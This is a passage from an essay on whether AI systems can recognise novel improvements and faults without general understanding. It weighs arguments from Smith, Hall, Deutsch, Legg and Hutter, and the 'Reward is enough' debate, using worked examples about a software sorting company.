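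A programmer could fix this case by having the computer record each stick's serial number. The trickster might then forge the number, but a good enough forgery would fool a person too. A person who heard about the trick would still understand that the file had gone to the wrong place. The person would show much of that understanding by finding the right stick and copying the file again, which an AI agent can also do. So programs can do part of what Smith asks, by checking their descriptions against new observations and changing the ones that fail.

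Caring is harder to define. Smith says that a system with judgement must face real threats and must "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, suggests that what AI lacks on this view may be a body that suffers the consequences, rather than brains. Having something at stake might well make a judge look for mistakes that nobody has asked about. But a consultant who didn't care whether the sorting company survived could still see that its customers needed version C. Smith could answer that the consultant cares about getting things right, but he would then have to explain how this differs from a reliable habit of checking and correcting one's answers.

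Keer had trouble telling which parts of Smith's book describe a specific mechanism and which are placeholders for a theory that doesn't exist yet. Smith also stretches "judgement" to include wisdom, prudence and even virtue. People often fall short of that ideal, so a machine could too and still assess research as well as most researchers do.

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that Smith's verdict on AI remains true. She argues that language models get the world "on a silver platter", in text whose writers have already divided it into categories. A model that points out a bad category may therefore be repeating a correction that a person made first. This is a good reason for caution, though people also inherit most of their categories, and AI can produce new ones, as in the Unique Games proof. But building a new concept to solve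 a stated problem is different from noticing that the problem is stated in the wrong terms.

### Does self-improvement have to begin with general ability?

Neither argument would matter much for self-improving AI if a system could start with little understanding and gain the rest by improving itself. Yampolskiy credits the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall with the objection that designing a better mind takes more than human ability, which self-improvement was supposed to provide. Yampolskiy calls this a kind of "Catch 22", because the system would need that ability before it could start improving itself.

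Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) reached a more hopeful conclusion about whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. There were reasons for doubt. AM and EURISKO had both stalled, and chimpanzees can learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. In theory, too, a system needs assumptions about what it will meet in order to learn quickly, and the stronger those assumptions are, the fewer subjects it can learn.

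Hall found his best counterexample in science. A scientist may hold the wrong assumptions for a whole career, but other scientists make different ones, and over time the community can find those that fit. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build something that worked like a scientific community. He therefore put the threshold at a community of AI systems with the ability of research scientists. That threshold is high, but the requirement isn't circular, because people can supply the ability needed to reach it.

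Some arithmetic shows what a threshold of this kind could mean. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

10 / (1 − *r*)

which is 20 points when *r* is 0.5 and 100 points when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, there is no limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and then works on itself. It might gain 20 per cent the first time and 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing. He also describes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that small improvements could add up to superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design successors, which in this example would keep *r* from falling too low.

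The value of *r* depends on the evaluator as well as the designer, because even a community of brilliant programmers would make no progress if it always kept the wrong version.

So far, AI systems have acquired research-level skill in mathematics mostly from human writing and from tests that people chose, which is how one would expect a system to get past Hall's threshold. Hall was less accurate about the details. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

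### If people can tell, can an algorithm?

The shortest argument against any special role for human judgement, from the 2009 LessWrong thread, is that if people can tell an improvement from a bug, an algorithm can too. It assumes that a computer could simulate everything relevant that people's brains and bodies do.

The physicist Roger Penrose disputed this assumption. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, he used Gödel's theorem to argue that mathematical understanding goes beyond computation, because mathematicians can see that a statement is true even when a given formal system cannot prove it. Critics usually reply that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and mathematicians have no proof that their own reasoning is consistent.

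Deutsch disagrees with Penrose here. He writes that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any universal computer can emulate any other. Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of the mind, according to Schrier, and said that his arguments did not rule out genuinely intelligent AI in principle. Both could therefore accept the argument's conclusion without changing their views about how developers train AI.

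The only algorithm this argument guarantees is a simulation of a whole person, including their memories, and it may be enormous. Hall recalls Turing's estimate that sixty programmers could write the program for an adult mind in fifty years. At a thousand digits a day each, they would write about a billion digits, which Hall considers too low. Turing preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it, so most of the knowledge would have come from education.

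A simulated engineer could recognise the value of version C, but it would also have general abilities, such as holding a conversation and planning a holiday. The argument therefore cannot settle whether recognising novelty requires general understanding. People may use general understanding for a task that doesn't require it. For example, they multiply using general-purpose brains, but a pocket calculator multiplies better without understanding anything else.

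### Keeping an improvement without judging it

Natural selection is a simpler process than a brain, yet it has kept many novel improvements. Organisms with useful inherited traits leave more offspring, so the traits spread. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly, and selection could favour flight without anyone having thought of it.

Hall finds evolution's progress encouraging for AI. A search that builds on its own results faces more possibilities as those results grow more complex, which is why AM stalled. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that something keeps its search manageable and that programmers might be able to copy it.

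But natural selection works by trying every variant. In the Stanford project, carrying out one idea about prompting took about 100 hours, so a laboratory that worked this way would need about 100,000 hours to test a thousand ideas. An engineer can reject most of a thousand designs after reading them.

Natural selection also fails to preserve most improvements. In a large population, a new mutation that increases an animal's expected number of offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. The rest mostly die out by chance while only a few animals carry them. The standard for success is also narrow, because losing its eyes counts as an improvement for a cave fish if it leaves more descendants as a result.

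Natural selection judges in the sense that it keeps better things more often than worse ones, but not in the sense of assessing an untested idea or having a reason that carries over to a new case. The same is true of the improvement loop described at the start, where any foresight has to come from the proposer.

Evolution shows that a process with no understanding can produce creatures that have some. A search therefore need not start with general understanding. But evolution took more than three billion years to do this, so it is a poor guide to how quickly such a search could work.

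### Fixed objectives that take general ability to pursue

Some objectives are so broad that only a very capable system could do well on them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

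Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that gives it rewards, and *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

If there are only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns 1 in the first environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.7 in all three scores 0.28, so it counts as more intelligent.

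The lengths depend on the programming language. In another language, the descriptions might take 1, 4 and 6 bits. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.40. The choice of language matters proportionally less for long descriptions, but it still matters. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make the supposedly ideal agent behave terribly. Benchmark averages have the same weighting problem. No program can calculate *K* in general, so one can only approximate the measure.

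Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence is fixed, but scoring well on it takes very general ability, so a fixed objective is compatible with general understanding. The formula leaves out what Deutsch cares about most, which is deciding what is worth rewarding, because every environment supplies its own reward. A chess player who gives up a winning position for a more interesting game would score lower.

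In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that a much simpler objective could have the same effect. They hypothesised that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could be enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean. To do this really well, it would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go, learn from conversation when to expect a mess and persuade children to be less messy.

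If the sorting company rewarded an agent for keeping customers, the agent could learn to value version C, much as a judge trained on customers' past choices could. If the agent also learned to predict its reward, it could judge new versions before releasing them.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number hides trade-offs between conflicting aims, much as Okasha found with theories. They argued that an agent should keep separate rewards for separate aims. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

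A small example shows why. Suppose a program displays lists on two screens, and the company doesn't mind whether dates run newest first or oldest first as long as both screens match. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for newest first on screens 1 and 2, and *c* and *d* the rewards for oldest first. The two matching designs earn *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, and the two mismatched ones earn *a* + *d* and *c* + *b*. But

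(*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) = (*a* + *d*) + (*c* + *b*)

so if the two matching designs earn the same, at least one mismatched design earns as much as they do. The company can solve this by letting the reward for the second screen depend on what the first one shows. The proof therefore rules out a narrow kind of reward without ruling out fixed objectives in general.

A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need to learn. An agent that discovered the value of version C only after losing customers for five years would be doing little more than natural selection does.

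### Everything maximises something

Any behaviour maximises some fixed function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever was done and 0 to everything else. This is true even of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, provided that the function can depend on which pair was on offer. It is also true of a falling stone, so saying that people, too, are always maximising some fixed objective doesn't distinguish them from anything else.

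A description that fits every possible outcome doesn't help us predict which one will happen. Suppose an engineer is about to pick one program from each of ten pairs. There are 1,024 possible sets of picks. "The engineer is maximising something" is compatible with all of them, whereas "the engineer always picks the faster program" is compatible with only one, provided the programs in each pair differ in speed.

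The dispute is therefore meaningful only if it is about standards that exist before the verdicts. These standards don't have to be put into words. A trained judge with frozen parameters counts as such a standard because it scores cases it wasn't trained on, and we can compare those scores with what people decide later.

Critics of fixed objectives can make the same mistake in reverse by claiming, after any discovery, that no earlier standard could have recognised it, since they can always find something about it that the standard left out. They could make the claim fairly by naming a kind of improvement in advance and predicting that no fixed evaluator will recognise it. Deutsch comes closest to a prediction, with his view that developers will have to stop training AI programs to meet testable objectives. But he also doubts that anyone can devise a test for thinking, which makes his position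 hard to refute whatever AI systems go on to do.

### Applying a standard, choosing one and finding one wrong

Applying a standard can take no understanding, as in timing a race with a stopwatch, or a great deal, as in judging whether a program meets its specification. Hall reports the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's view that early attempts to automate programming failed because a useful specification is much simpler than the program it describes, and working out what it means can take arbitrary knowledge of the world. The systems that eventually learned to write complex programs were language models trained on an enormous range of human writing, which fits Steinberg's explanation.

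*Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of fixed objectives, supports the same conclusion. Its kitchen robot needs broad knowledge to pursue a simple goal, which suggests that applying some fixed objectives requires general understanding. But broad knowledge may not be sufficient. Language models know more facts than any researcher, yet most did no better than chance at choosing between the proposals in TASTE.

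Deutsch and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* are mainly concerned with choosing a standard. Some of these choices are easy to automate. If the company has five possible tests and ten years of sales records, a short program can find which test best predicted renewals. But the program can't devise a sixth test or judge whether renewals are worth predicting, a question that leads back to the regress of standards. Deutsch gives good reasons to think that people can do these things and that a chess engine can't, but he doesn't show that training on a fixed objective could never produce a system that can.

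Smith's argument applies most directly to finding that a standard is wrong. This can be easier than choosing a better one, because a single failure may be enough to show that the standard is wrong. Even the simple script that turned each week's crashes into new tests could find gaps in the company's standard.

But the script can detect only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to record. Suppose version B puts names beginning with Å among the As, where an English reader would look for them. In Swedish, Å comes after Z, so customers in Stockholm can't find the names they want. Nothing crashes, and the test file takes seven seconds as before. To see the fault from the program alone, an evaluator has to know the order of the Swedish alphabet and think to apply it to software that everyone had been judging by its speed.

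Nobody can list all the facts that might matter in this way. That is the best reason to think that recognising unanticipated faults and improvements takes general understanding. But such understanding comes in degrees. An evaluator that knows about alphabets but not accounting will catch some faults and miss others, and so will an engineer who has never had a Swedish customer.
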